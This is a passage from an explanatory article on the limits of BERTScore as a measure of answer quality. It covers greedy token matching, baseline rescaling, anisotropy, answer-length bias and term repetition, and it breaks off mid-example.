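# Limits of BERTScore as a measure of answer quality: term repetition, relevance and correctness

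## How BERTScore compares an answer with a reference

BERTScore is a metric that scores a machine-generated text (the candidate) by how closely its words match those of a reference, a text that counts as a good answer. It compares words using vectors from a language model, so "imported" can count as close to "foreign". *BERTScore* (Zhang, Kishore and colleagues, 2019) introduced the metric for machine translation and image captioning. Researchers have since applied it to summaries, dialogue and answers to questions.

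An answer can share many words with a good answer and still fail to answer the question. This is mostly not a problem for translations, because one that closely matches a good translation is usually good too. Someone who explains photosynthesis as "the process of photosynthesis" has reused the most distinctive word in any likely reference but explained nothing. Whether BERTScore gives such an answer a high score depends on how it pairs words and how it turns those pairs into a score.

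### Scoring text against references

The most trusted way to test generated text is to have people read it, but this is too slow to repeat every time a developer adjusts a system, which may be hundreds of times. Schmidtová, Mahamood and Dušek (2026), in *Never Truly Out of Fashion*, regard automatic metrics as a structural necessity for this reason. Someone writes or picks a good output, called a reference, for each test item in advance, and a program then compares every later system's output with it.

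The older programs of this kind count exact matches between n-grams, which are sequences of n consecutive words. BLEU, long the standard in machine translation, measures the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. It usually calculates this share for sequences of one, two, three and four words, takes the geometric mean of the four results and applies a penalty to very short candidates. ROUGE, the usual choice for summaries, measures the share of the reference's n-grams that also occur in the candidate. A variant, ROUGE-L, finds the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed.

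Exact matching fails when two sentences mean the same thing but use different words. Zhang and colleagues illustrate this with the reference "people like foreign cars". The candidate "people like visiting places abroad" shares the adjacent words "people like" with the reference, while "consumers prefer imported cars" shares only "cars". BLEU therefore ranks the first candidate higher, although the second means the same as the reference. METEOR, which also matches word stems, synonyms and paraphrases using outside resources, ranks them the same way.

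BLEU can also barely change when a different word order reverses the meaning. Changing "A because B" to "B because A" swaps cause and effect, but if A and B are long phrases, nearly all the two-word sequences stay the same. A BLEU score based only on single words and two-word sequences therefore barely drops.

### From words to vectors

BERTScore measures the degree of similarity between an answer and a reference instead of requiring exact word matches. A language model first splits each text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It usually keeps common words whole and splits rare ones into character sequences that appeared often in its training text.

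The model then turns each token into a contextual embedding, a list of numbers (a vector) that depends on the surrounding text. "Bank" gets a different vector next to "river" than next to "loan", whereas older word embeddings gave it the same vector everywhere. Models such as BERT, after which the metric is named, learn to produce these embeddings during training, usually by predicting hidden words.

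To compare two tokens, BERTScore takes the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(\mathbf{r},\mathbf{c}) = \frac{\mathbf{r}\cdot\mathbf{c}}{\lVert\mathbf{r}\rVert\,\lVert\mathbf{c}\rVert}$$

Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. The software first scales every vector to length 1, so it only has to compute the dot product.

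A model like BERT has many layers, and each layer produces its own set of embeddings. Zhang and colleagues tested each layer on translations from 2016 that people had rated, and kept the layer whose scores agreed best with the ratings. For RoBERTa-large, a 24-layer relative of BERT, that was layer 17; the last few layers did clearly worse. RoBERTa-large is still the default for English in Zhang and colleagues' software, but the package page, PyPI's *BERTScore*, recommends a newer model, DeBERTa-xlarge-MNLI, for closer agreement with human ratings. According to the page, the software supports about 130 models. Two BERTScores are comparable only if the same model and layer produced them, so authors are asked to report a code that identifies their settings.

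### The calculation

Call the reference's token vectors **r**₁ to **r**ₘ and the candidate's **c**₁ to **c**ₙ, all of length 1. The calculation has four steps.

1. Run both texts through the language model, separately, to get the vectors.
2. Compute the similarity of every reference token to every candidate token, which gives a table of m × n numbers.
3. For each token, find the most similar token in the other text. This is greedy matching: each token takes its best partner, whether or not another token has already taken the same one.
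4. Average the best matches.

The average over the candidate's tokens is precision (P), and the average over the reference's tokens is recall (R). F1 is their harmonic mean, which lies closer to the lower of the two:

$$P = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\max_{i}\,\mathbf{r}_i\cdot\mathbf{c}_j \qquad R = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\max_{j}\,\mathbf{r}_i\cdot\mathbf{c}_j \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

This example uses made-up similarities to show how the parts of BERTScore work. The reference is "people like foreign cars", and the candidate is "consumers prefer cars", which omits that the cars are foreign.

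| | people | like | foreign | cars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **consumers** | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| **prefer** | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| **cars** | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.95 |

Precision is the average of the highest number in each row (0.80, 0.85 and 0.95), which is 0.867. Recall is the average of the highest number in each column (0.80, 0.85, 0.55 and 0.95), which is 0.788. F1 is 0.825. The missing word, "foreign", lowers recall but not precision, because every token in the candidate has a close match in the reference. "Foreign" has no close match in the candidate, so BERTScore matches it with "cars", which is also the match for "cars" in the reference, and gives it 0.55. A token never scores zero merely because its counterpart is missing.

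When an item has several references, the software scores the candidate against each and keeps the highest result. BERT and RoBERTa can process at most 510 tokens of ordinary text, and the software cuts off the rest, so the end of a very long answer doesn't affect its score.

#### Idf weighting

In the plain version "the" counts as much as "photosynthesis". An optional weighting gives more influence to tokens that occur in few of the references. With M references in the test set, the inverse document frequency (idf) of a token w is

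$$\mathrm{idf}(w) = -\log\left(\frac{\text{number of references containing } w}{M}\right)$$

A token that occurs in every reference gets a weight of 0. One that occurs in 10 references out of 1,000 gets about 4.6, using natural logarithms. A small correction, adding one to the counts, takes care of tokens that no reference contains. Recall then becomes a weighted average:

$$R_{\mathrm{idf}} = \frac{\sum_i \mathrm{idf}(r_i)\,\max_j \mathbf{r}_i\cdot\mathbf{c}_j}{\sum_i \mathrm{idf}(r_i)}$$

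Suppose "people" and "like" in the example have weight 1, "cars" 3 and "foreign" 4. Recall drops from 0.788 to 0.744 because the missing word now has a larger share of the total weight. Precision is weighted the same way over the candidate's tokens, so each repeat of a rare term also gets the higher weight.

The inverse document frequency weights are computed from the references alone, so they stay the same for every system under test. Zhang and colleagues left out term frequency, the other half of the tf-idf formula used in search engines, because a word is likely to occur only once in a single sentence. That is reasonable for translated sentences, but less obviously so for an answer that repeats itself. The software leaves the weighting off by default, and according to its PyPI page, the weights become unreliable when the set of references is small.

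#### Baseline rescaling

Cosine similarity can run from −1 to 1, but in practice BERTScores crowd into a much narrower band near the top. Baseline rescaling spreads them out. For each language and model, Zhang and colleagues paired random sentences from a large web crawl, a million pairs in all, and averaged their scores to get a baseline b. The adjustment, shown here for recall, is

$$\hat{R} = \frac{R-b}{1-b}$$

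A score equal to the baseline becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1. The software's sample files have an F1 of 0.959 before rescaling and 0.759 after, which implies a baseline of about 0.83.

Because rescaling is linear, it cannot change which of two candidates has the higher recall or the higher precision. But it changes the values themselves, which can greatly affect how a reader interprets them. In the BERTScore paper, an English-to-German translation system had a raw F1 of 0.867, and a German-to-English system had 0.943. After rescaling, the scores were 0.656 and 0.664. Nearly all of the raw gap came from the use of different embedding models, a multilingual model for German text and RoBERTa for English.

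### No question, and no limit on reuse

BERTScore does not use the question when it scores an answer. The paper defines a metric as a function of the reference and the candidate, and the software likewise accepts only those two. If the reference is "Paris", the candidate "Paris" gets the same score whether the question was about the capital of France or the home of the Louvre. The question affects the score only through the reference, and only to the extent that the reference's wording reflects it.

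BERTScore matches tokens greedily, so any number of candidate tokens can pair with the same reference token. BLEU counts each n-gram in the reference as matched at most once. Suppose the candidate is "cars cars cars" and the reference mentions cars once. BLEU credits one of the three words, while BERTScore can pair all three with that one "cars", counting the full similarity of each pair in the precision average. These similarities depend on the embeddings, which change when a word is surrounded by copies of itself. Recall offers some protection, because repeating "cars" does little to match the reference's other words.

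### The original tests

Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on the output of 363 systems. Of these, 351 were translation systems from the 2016, 2017 and 2018 editions of WMT, an annual machine translation competition, and 12 were entries in a 2015 image captioning contest. None of the systems answered questions or wrote definitions, and all of them predate today's language models.

The main translation tests used the 149 systems from 2018. For single sentences, the tests measured how closely the metric's ranking of translations matched people's ranking, using Kendall's rank correlation (1 for identical order, 0 for no relation). From German into English, BERTScore's F1 reached 0.550 and BLEU 0.415. From Chinese into English, they reached 0.264 and 0.178. BERTScore beat BLEU by similar margins for most languages. This was a real advance, but a correlation of 0.264 means that the metric and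 people still disagreed a great deal about individual sentences.

Metrics match human ratings more easily when scores are averaged over whole systems, and even BLEU's correlation with human ratings was often above 0.95 at that level. The exception was Turkish into English, where only five systems took part. BLEU had a correlation of 0.657 there, while BERTScore's F1 had 0.499 and its recall just 0.054. The authors found that the best measure varied among precision, recall and F1, and they recommended F1 because it was the most reliable across settings.

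The captioning results fit that advice badly. The paper uses a measure called M1, which is the share of a system's captions that people judged to be at least as good as a human's. It reports how well each metric correlated with M1 across the twelve systems.

| Metric | Correlation with M1 |
|---|---|
| BERTScore recall, with idf weighting | 0.917 |
| BERTScore recall | 0.888 |
| CharacTER (character edits) | 0.800 |
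| METEOR | 0.606 |
| BERTScore F1 | 0.322 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.090 |
| BLEU | −0.019 |
| BERTScore precision | −0.105 |

Zhang and colleagues write that BERTScore beat all the general-purpose metrics here by large margins, but only its recall did. F1, the version they recommend and the one most people report, scored well below METEOR, and precision was useless. This is probably because a caption can correctly mention something in the picture that no reference mentions, which lowers its precision. With only twelve systems, the exact figures are not very reliable, but the gap between 0.888 for recall and −0.105 for precision is hard to attribute to chance.

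A smaller test on shortened texts gave a similar result. Recall correlated at 0.64 with people's ratings of how much meaning a shortened text kept, and precision at 0.36. Precision correlated better with ratings of grammar, at 0.47 compared with 0.29 for recall. Precision and recall measure different things, and F1 combines them, so a change in F1 alone doesn't show which one changed.

The BERTScore paper also tests whether the metric can tell paraphrases from sentences that merely look alike. One dataset, QQP, contains pairs of questions from the website Quora, some of them duplicates and others related but different. Another, PAWS, contains deliberately hard pairs made by swapping words, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". The paper measures performance by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen true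 paraphrase scores higher than a randomly chosen false one, so guessing gives 0.5.

| Metric | AUC on QQP | AUC on PAWS |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore F1 | 0.761 | 0.685 |
| METEOR | 0.755 | 0.532 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.740 | 0.536 |
| BLEU | 0.707 | 0.527 |
| CharacTER | 0.698 | 0.650 |
| chrF++ (character and word sequences) | 0.577 | 0.608 |

BERTScore kept the highest score in this group and dropped less than most other metrics, although CharacTER dropped even less and chrF++ rose from a low start. An AUC of 0.685 still means that the false paraphrase scores higher than the true one in nearly one comparison out of three. The sentences are questions, but the test measures whether two questions mean the same thing, not whether an answer fits a question.

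In an appendix, Zhang and colleagues ranked 560 translated sentences from most to least similar to their references, once by human rating and once by BERTScore's F1, and examined sentences that the two rankings placed far apart. One translation gave a lack of English as an obstacle to finding work, where the reference had a lack of German. It ranked 558th by human rating but 131st by BERTScore. BERTScore also underrated a translation that gave a man's height as about 1.80 metres where the reference had 5ft 11in, ranking it 551st when people had ranked it 124th. They concluded that BERTScore has difficulty detecting factual errors, and noted that BLEU has the same weakness.

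### Use in 2025 and 2026

BERTScore is still widely used seven years after its introduction. It runs quickly, and scored nearly 200 pairs of sentences a second on a single graphics card of the time. *Order in the Evaluation Court* (2026) analysed 14,171 papers published at four language-technology conferences between 2020 and 2025. It found BERTScore in 886 papers, compared with 2,384 for BLEU and 1,838 for ROUGE, both older metrics. In summarisation, BERTScore comes second only to ROUGE. BERTScore also trails both metrics in medicine, where *Natural Language Generation in Healthcare* (2025) reviewed 113 studies and found ROUGE in 74, BLEU in 60 and BERTScore in 20.

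Researchers often report such scores without human ratings. Schmidtová and colleagues searched 24,291 papers on text generation, going back to 1952, and found that 57.8% used only automatic metrics. Papers that do report human ratings nearly always include automatic scores too.

Few authors explain what they take a BERTScore to mean. For *Order in the Evaluation Court*, annotators read 50 randomly chosen papers and noted whether each mention of a metric stated what quality it was meant to measure. They found such a statement in 12% of BLEU mentions and in no BERTScore mentions. The paper recommends metrics like BERTScore over BLEU when a reference exists, because they give credit for paraphrase, but it lists BERTScore among the metrics to avoid as primary evidence that answers to questions are factually accurate.

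## What score unrelated text receives

With the default English model, two random sentences from the web have an average raw BERTScore of about 0.83. A raw score of 0.85 is only slightly above that average, and baseline rescaling turns it into roughly 0.11. To interpret a score, a reader has to know what unrelated text would score under the same conditions. That depends on the language model, the length of the answer, and the number and length of the references.

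### Why unrelated words look similar

If a language model's vectors pointed evenly in all directions, the cosine similarity of two random words would average zero. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured this average in the early models ELMo, BERT and GPT-2 and found it was above zero in almost every layer. In GPT-2 it was about 0.6 in layers 2 to 8 and rose to nearly 1 in the last layer, where the vectors of any two words point in almost the same direction. Researchers call this unevenness anisotropy and often describe the vectors as lying in a narrow cone.

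Anisotropic vectors can still be useful. Ethayarajh found that the vectors for one word in two different contexts are more similar than those for two different words. But how to interpret a similarity score depends on the model's average for random pairs. A score of 0.95 indicates a close match if that average is 0, but a less similar pair than a random one if it is 0.99. Ethayarajh therefore subtracted each layer's random average from the measurements, which is close to what baseline rescaling does.

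Timkey and van Schijndel (2021), in *All Bark and No Bite*, traced most of this similarity to a few dimensions. A cosine is a sum with one term per dimension, so averaging a term over many random pairs gives that dimension's contribution. They did this for 500,000 pairs of tokens from Wikipedia, using four models with 768 dimensions each and two older, context-free word embeddings, Word2Vec and GloVe.

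| Model | Average cosine of random tokens | Share from the largest dimension |
|---|---|---|
| XLNet, layer 11 | 0.981 | over 99% |
| GPT-2, layer 12 | 0.885 | 76% |
| RoBERTa (12-layer version), layer 12 | 0.745 | 66% |
| BERT, layer 11 | 0.506 | 88% |
| Word2Vec | 0.130 | 3% |
| GloVe | 0.104 | 11% |

These "rogue" dimensions also affect which pairs look most alike. When Timkey and van Schijndel removed the top three from RoBERTa's last layer, the new similarity scores explained only 30% of the variation in the original ones. The rogue dimensions respond strongly to full stops and to the first position in a text, so part of the similarity between two sentences may come from punctuation.

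Timkey and van Schijndel propose standardising the vectors by subtracting each dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This made cosine similarity agree better with people's ratings of word similarity in almost all layers. BERTScore may work worse with a model's last layers because a few dimensions dominate the similarity there, even though the vectors still contain the information about meaning. However, they tested pairs of words and used a smaller RoBERTa than BERTScore's default, so they did not establish how much standardising would improve BERTScore.

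Researchers disagree about how widespread anisotropy is. Godey, Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers*, found it in models trained on data other than text, and argue that it may come from the transformer architecture itself. Machina and Mercer (2024), in *Anisotropy is Not Inherent to Transformers*, found a counterexample in the large Pythia models, whose vectors are spread evenly.

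Researchers also disagree about whether anisotropy, the uneven spread of the vectors, does any harm. *On Isotropy Calibration of Transformers* (2021) questions whether correcting it is useful, and *Stable Anisotropic Regularization* (2023) reports better performance on language tasks after making the vectors even less evenly spread. The dominant dimensions may also have a function. Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff, in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task Specific Knowledge*, found that after further training, a single dominant dimension could be enough to perform a task with few errors. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues, in *Not a nuisance but a useful heuristic*, link the dominant dimensions in the last layer to a tendency to predict frequent words. These findings are reasons to be careful about deleting dimensions, but they don't make the raw cosines of a model like RoBERTa any easier to interpret,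 because a model can perform well while its unrelated tokens have a similarity of 0.7.

### Why the best match raises the floor

BERTScore scores two unrelated texts higher than the average similarity between their tokens, because it matches each token to the most similar token in the other text. Suppose, for illustration, that the similarities between unrelated tokens are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of 0.70 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest of 5 similarities then averages 0.76, the highest of 20 averages 0.79, and the highest of 50 averages 0.81.

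Real similarities are not independent, but more tokens still give more chances of a good accidental match. Other things being equal, an unrelated answer gets higher precision when the reference is longer and higher recall when the answer is longer. Keeping the highest score among several references raises its score further.

### A floor made from real questions

In *RECOM*, Krishnappa, Das and colleagues (2026) measured the BERTScore that answers receive when they are compared with the references for a different question. They took questions from r/AskReddit, a forum for open questions such as "What is the least stressful job?", and used the direct replies to each one as references. The typical question had 14 replies, but some had far more, which raised the mean to 56. All the replies date from September 2025 or later, after the training data of the tested models.

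Five open-weight models, each with 7 to 10 billion parameters, answered the questions in under 50 words. Krishnappa and colleagues dropped every question that any model refused to answer, which left 11,528. The prompt told the models not to restate the question, so the results provide little evidence about answers that restate it.

The random-pair floor is the score when each question's replies are matched with an answer the same model wrote for a different question. Both conditions use the same set of answers, so they have the same overall length and style and differ only in whether the answer belongs to the question. The figures below are percentages.

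| Metric | Range across the five models | Random-pair floor |
|---|---|---|
| BERTScore F1, raw | 85.3–86.6 | 84.25 |
| BERTScore F1, rescaled | 19.8–26.6 | 13.8 |
| BERTScore precision, rescaled | 16.7–27.1 | 9.5 |
| BERTScore recall, rescaled | 34.6–37.9 | 29.0 |
| BLEU, single words only | 21.1–22.6 | 16.6 |
| ROUGE-L | 16.7–21.8 | 12.3 |
| Sentence-embedding cosine | 28.6–29.2 | 4.7 |

A model with a raw F1 of 86% therefore scores only about two points higher than answers to the wrong question. The figure does not mean that the model's answers are 86% similar to what people wrote.

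The rescaled floor is 13.8%, although rescaling is supposed to put random pairs at zero. Nearly all of the difference comes from keeping the best match among many replies. When Krishnappa and colleagues averaged over the replies instead, the floor was between −1.5% and 2.6%, depending on the model. The standard baseline was about right for a single reference, but scoring against the best of several references requires measuring a new floor.

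### What rescaling changes

The same results show how rescaling makes differences between scores look larger. The highest and lowest of the five raw F1 scores are 1.25 points apart, but after rescaling they are 6.8 points apart. Rescaling divides every difference by one minus the baseline. Krishnappa and colleagues used layer 12 of RoBERTa-large, for which their figures imply a baseline of about 0.817, so each difference grows by a factor of about 5.5.

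The adjustment multiplies the variation between questions by the same factor as the gaps between models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the model with the highest F1, the standard deviation rose from 0.026 to 0.14. The gaps therefore stay the same size relative to that variation, and the models stay in the same order. Zhang and colleagues intended the adjustment only to make scores easier to read.

### Comparison with sentence embeddings

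Unrelated texts can have a low cosine similarity, depending on the model that produces the vectors. A sentence-embedding model produces one vector for a whole text, and its developers usually train it to produce similar vectors for texts with related meanings and dissimilar vectors for unrelated texts. With one such model, MPNet, the answers in RECOM had an average cosine similarity of about 29% with the replies to their own question and 4.7% with the replies to a different question.

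That comparison is uneven because the BERTScore figures use the best reply and the cosine figures use the average over all replies. Krishnappa and colleagues give both versions, and in each, cosine separates real answers from random ones more clearly than BERTScore does. With the best reply, cosine scores were 56–59% for real answers and 17–20% for random ones.

Cosine similarity and BERTScore precision are on different scales, so the paper also reports Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by a standard deviation. Between real and random answers, d was about 2 for cosine similarity and about 0.8 for BERTScore precision. The paper suggests that the gap comes from how the sentence models were trained, but it did not test a sentence model trained in another way.

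Cosine was almost useless for comparing the five models. Their scores were within 0.6 points of each other, and d was below 0.1 for every pair. BERTScore precision seemed much better, with a d of up to 0.63, until Krishnappa and colleagues accounted for answer length.

### How answer length affects scores

All five models had the same 50-word limit, but their typical answers differed a lot in length. The table gives each model's rescaled precision and the precision of its answers when matched with other questions, both in percent.

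| Model | Mean words | Precision | Precision on other questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 11.9 | 27.1 | 14 |
| Falcon3-10B | 15.1 | 25.4 | 12 |
| Mistral-7B | 27.3 | 19.1 | 8.0 |
| Granite3.1-Dense-8B | 32.4 | 16.9 | 6.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.8 | 16.7 | 6.4 |

Ranking the models by precision puts them in order from shortest to longest answers. To remove the effect of length, Krishnappa and colleagues pooled all 57,640 answers, fitted one straight line predicting score from word count, and compared how far each model's scores fell from that line. They used a single line because fitting one to each model would have automatically removed every difference between the models' averages.

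The largest d for precision fell from 0.63 to 0.09. If the differences between two models' scores follow a bell curve, one model scores higher than the other on 74% of questions at a d of 0.63 and on 54% at 0.09. For F1, the largest d fell from 0.53 to 0.11. For MoverScore, a related metric that matches words differently, it fell only from 0.37 to 0.34, so the adjustment does not remove every difference between models.

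Better quality is unlikely to be the main reason that shorter answers score higher. Qwen leads Llama by 10.4 points on its own questions, but it still leads by about 7.6 points when both models' answers belong to other questions (last column of the table). Roughly three quarters of its lead is therefore unrelated to how well it answered. Some of the remaining three points may reflect quality, and with only five models, a correction for length could remove a real advantage of models that happen to be concise.

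Krishnappa and colleagues attribute the advantage of concise answers to how precision works with several references. A concise answer can closely match one of the short replies, and the score keeps only the best match. A long answer contains more words that no short reply covers, and each one lowers the average. Recall is expected to work the other way, because more words mean more accidental matches.

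Length matters much less for telling real answers from random ones. It explained only about 7% of the variation in the score gap between them for F1 and 10% for precision. This is expected, since each answer appears in both conditions.

RECOM has no factual questions, but Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025) found a length problem with those too in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*. They studied tests of methods that estimate how unsure a language model is about its answer. A good method assigns more uncertainty to wrong answers, so testing it requires knowing which answers are wrong. Researchers often use ROUGE or BERTScore to decide this, counting every answer that scores above some cutoff as correct.

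Santilli and colleagues compared seven ways of deciding whether an answer is correct, on four datasets and four models. They also included two methods that only measured answer length. These looked competitive when correctness was decided with word-overlap or embedding metrics, but came last when it was decided with language models. The length bias in the metrics had inflated the results of methods that also depended on length. The clearest evidence concerns ROUGE-L's F1, which gives short answers higher scores. They report similar problems for BERTScore but do not isolate how much of the distortion it causes.

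They also asked people whether 450 answers were equivalent to the references, with four annotators for each answer. BERTScore's agreement with people depended heavily on the cutoff, and the best cutoff varied between datasets. They settled on 0.8, which is lower than the average score of two random sentences if they used the default English model. A low cutoff makes sense here because the models answered in full sentences, while the references in these datasets are often just a name or a date. But a fixed threshold means little when answers and references differ in length.

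### What language models made of the same answers

Krishnappa and colleagues checked their results by using three language models to grade the answers. These LLM judges, Phi-4, Gemma-3-27B and Yi-1.5-34B, came from developers that had made none of the five models under test. On a sample of 1,000 questions, each judge rated relevance from 1 to 5, given only the question and the answer. Each judge also rated how well the answer reflected the views in the replies, when shown up to 50 of them.

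| Rating | Real answers | Answers to other questions | Cohen's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 4.07–4.59 | 1.20–1.21 | 3.2–3.5 |
| Agreement with the replies | 2.85–3.20 | 1.11–1.18 | 2.0–2.4 |

The judges separated real answers from random ones far more sharply than BERTScore did, and they judged relevance without any reference. They also agreed closely with one another, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.90 for relevance and 0.85 for agreement with the replies, where 1 is perfect agreement. But half of the items were answers to the wrong question, which are easy to spot, so these figures probably overstate how well the judges would agree on the real answers alone.

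The judges' scores, like the automatic metrics, differed little between the five models. On agreement with the replies, no pair of models had a d above 0.16. On relevance, the largest d was between 0.40 and 0.57, depending on the judge, and the models with longer answers scored higher, whereas BERTScore precision had been higher for those with shorter answers. A developer could therefore get nearly opposite rankings of these models from BERTScore precision and from a judge, and answer length would account for much of both rankings.

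Krishnappa and colleagues had no human ratings of the answers and no independent ranking of the five models. The models may be about equally good, in which case similar scores would be correct. Settling this would require models with a known and larger gap in quality. The questions also come from the busiest threads of an opinion forum, where a popular reply can be false and a good answer can be one that nobody else thought of.

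The random-pair test is also easy, because any reader would notice at once that an answer about pop tarts doesn't address a question about stressful jobs. The floor doesn't show what score BERTScore gives to an answer that stays on the subject but says nothing about it, or to one that is relevant but false. A useful metric has to score actual answers above the floor, but doing so doesn't prove that it measures quality.

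### Fixed phrases that ignore the input

Even a phrase that answers no question can score well. In *What Are We Actually Decoding?*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) examined attempts to use recordings of a person's brain activity to reconstruct the speech they were hearing. To test the field's metrics, they scored a few fixed phrases that did not depend on the recordings.

The table also gives the word error rate, which is the number of words one would have to insert, delete or replace to get the reference, divided by the reference's length. A rate near 1 means almost nothing is right.

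| Fixed output | BERTScore F1 | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| "the the" | 0.868 | 0.953 |
| "the" | 0.826 | 0.965 |
| "In the eye the" | 0.814 | 0.964 |
| "I don't know" | 0.800 | 0.997 |

The highest of these scores, for a phrase of two function words, is above the score of about 0.84 that another group had reported for text decoded from real brain recordings. The other three phrases scored below 0.84, and the two papers may differ in data and settings. Still, a score of about 0.84 is poor evidence that a system has recovered what someone heard if two function words can score higher.

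If these are raw scores from the default English model, rescaling would put "I don't know", "In the eye the" and "the" below zero and lower the real decoder's score to about 0.05. But "the the" would still score higher than the decoder, at about 0.22.

*What Are We Actually Decoding?* attributes such scores to the overlap between short, repetitive or very common fragments and patterns found in almost any text. Even so, it is odd that, in the first two rows, adding a second "the" raised F1 by 0.042, since the longer output contains no more information.

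## What happens when an answer repeats or copies words

If a word always had the same vector, "the the" would score the same as "the", because both copies would match the same reference word equally well and averaging their scores would change nothing. The rise from 0.826 to 0.868 must therefore come from changes in the word's vector, which depends on the words around it.

Repetition can affect a BERTScore through the words that the candidate shares with the reference, and through the way repeated words change each other's vectors. Which effect is stronger depends on how the answer reuses words. Restating the term that the question asks about, as in "osmosis is the osmosis of water", tends to raise the score. Looping, a well-known fault of language models in which a phrase keeps repeating, lowers it. Copying a source, for example by returning a whole article instead of a summary, can raise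 or lower the score, depending on how closely the source resembles the reference.

### Why a word tends to match itself

A model like BERT starts with the same vector for a token wherever it occurs, and each layer then adjusts that vector to the surrounding text. Two occurrences of a word therefore start out alike and become less similar in later layers, and BERTScore depends on how much they differ at the layer it uses.

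Ethayarajh measured how much a word's vector changes with context, using sentences that share words, such as one about a dog running on a road and one about a dog trying to get bacon off its back. A word's self-similarity is the average cosine between its vectors in different contexts, minus the average for random words. Self-similarity fell in the higher layers of all three models tested. The default BERTScore model uses a fairly high layer, 17 of 24, so two copies of a word will be similar there but not identical. On average, a single fixed vector per word could explain less than 5% of the variation in that word's vectors.

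Ethayarajh found that the vectors for "the", "of" and "to" were among the least similar from one context to another, in every layer. These words don't have many meanings, so Ethayarajh attributes the result to the variety of contexts they occur in. Many of the words that two English sentences share are function words, and the variation in their vectors should limit how much a candidate gains from sharing them. A technical term such as "osmosis" occurs in a narrower range of contexts and probably has a more consistent vector. But Ethayarajh did not examine technical terms separately or test RoBERTa-large.

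### How much shared words count

Kaster, Zhao and Eger (2021), in *Global Explainability of BERT-Based Evaluation Metrics by Disentangling along Linguistic Factors*, estimated what drives the scores of BERTScore and similar metrics. They fitted a linear regression that explains a metric's score for two sentences by four kinds of similarity:

$$\text{score} = \alpha\cdot\text{meaning} + \beta\cdot\text{syntax} + \gamma\cdot\text{overlap} + \delta\cdot\text{morphology} + \epsilon$$

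Meaning is a human rating of how well one sentence expresses the other. Syntax compares the sentences' grammatical structure, and morphology compares features such as tense and number. Overlap is the share of single words the sentences have in common. Every variable has the same spread, so the coefficients are comparable. A coefficient of 0.61 for overlap means that the score rises by 0.61 standard deviations when overlap rises by one standard deviation and the other factors stay the same.

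The table gives the coefficients for meaning and overlap on translations from the WMT competition and sentence pairs from a semantic similarity benchmark (STS). BLEURT is a metric trained on human ratings of translations, and Sentence-BERT is a sentence-embedding model.

| Metric | Meaning (WMT) | Overlap (WMT) | Meaning (STS) | Overlap (STS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERTScore | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.12 | 0.67 |
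| MoverScore | 0.28 | 0.64 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| BLEURT | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.62 | 0.19 |
| Sentence-BERT | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.73 | 0.14 |

The four factors explain 74% of the variation in BERTScore on the translations and 69% on the other pairs. In both datasets, shared words have a much larger weight than shared meaning. This is odd for a metric designed to give credit for paraphrase, though BERTScore still gives paraphrases far more credit than BLEU does.

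The regression probably understates the weight of meaning, because human ratings of meaning are noisy, while a program can count shared words exactly. When two related factors go into a regression and one is noisy, part of its influence ends up in the other's coefficient. But meaning had a much higher weight for Sentence-BERT with the same ratings, so noise can't explain the whole difference between the metrics.

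Kaster and colleagues count each shared word only once, so their result covers answers that contain the reference's words but not the effect of repeating those words.

They also tested cases where word overlap and meaning conflict. For 1,452 sentences, they compared a professional paraphrase, which shared about half of the original's words, with a copy that swapped the original's nouns and shared 99% of its words. BERTScore and the other metrics scored the swapped copy clearly higher. However, some of these copies are clumsy rather than false. In one, a shark injures a teenager "on dive lobster" instead of "on lobster dive", which most readers would still understand.

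A second test used 100 sentences from PAWS, a dataset in which word swaps do change the meaning, for example by reversing which company buys the other. The true paraphrases shared 84% of the original's words on average, compared with 94% for the false ones. The metrics tended to score the true paraphrases slightly higher, though BERTScore did so less reliably than Sentence-BERT. This fits the AUC of 0.685 that Zhang and colleagues found on PAWS. BERTScore can detect a swap when both paraphrases share about as many words with the original, but a large gap in word overlap can affect the score more than the difference in meaning does.

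BERTScore matches human ratings much better when word overlap is held constant. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Evaluation Metrics for Paraphrase Generation*, picked pairs of candidate paraphrases that differed about equally in wording from the input sentence but clearly differed in meaning, according to another language model. They then correlated each pair's difference in BERTScore with its difference in human ratings. For 583 pairs from Twitter, the correlation was 0.785, compared with 0.574 for a ROUGE score based on single words and 0.067 for BLEU. For 200 Chinese pairs, BERTScore's correlation was 0.576. BERTScore therefore measures meaning as well as overlap, and fails mainly when an answer with the wrong content uses the right words.

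### An illustrative example: osmosis

The following example shows how an uninformative answer can score higher than a better one. Suppose the similarity is 0.96 between two copies of the same word, 0.90 between related words and 0.82 between unrelated words. These values are chosen to resemble raw scores from a model that gives even unrelated words a high similarity. Each word counts as one token, and there is no idf weighting or rescaling.

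The reference is "osmosis is the movement of water across a membrane". The candidates are:

- A, which is empty: "osmosis is the osmosis of osmosis"
- B, which is correct: "water passing through a thin barrier"
- C, which is B with two words in front: "osmosis is water passing through a thin barrier"

All six words of A occur in the reference, so its precision is 0.960. Greedy matching lets all three uses of "osmosis" pair with the same reference word. Four of the nine reference words occur in A ("osmosis", "is", "the" and "of"), and the other five have to settle for an unrelated word:

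$$R_A = \frac{4(0.96) + 5(0.82)}{9} = 0.882$$

B shares "water" and "a" with the reference. "Passing", "through" and "barrier" are related to "movement", "across" and "membrane", and "thin" is unrelated to anything there. This gives

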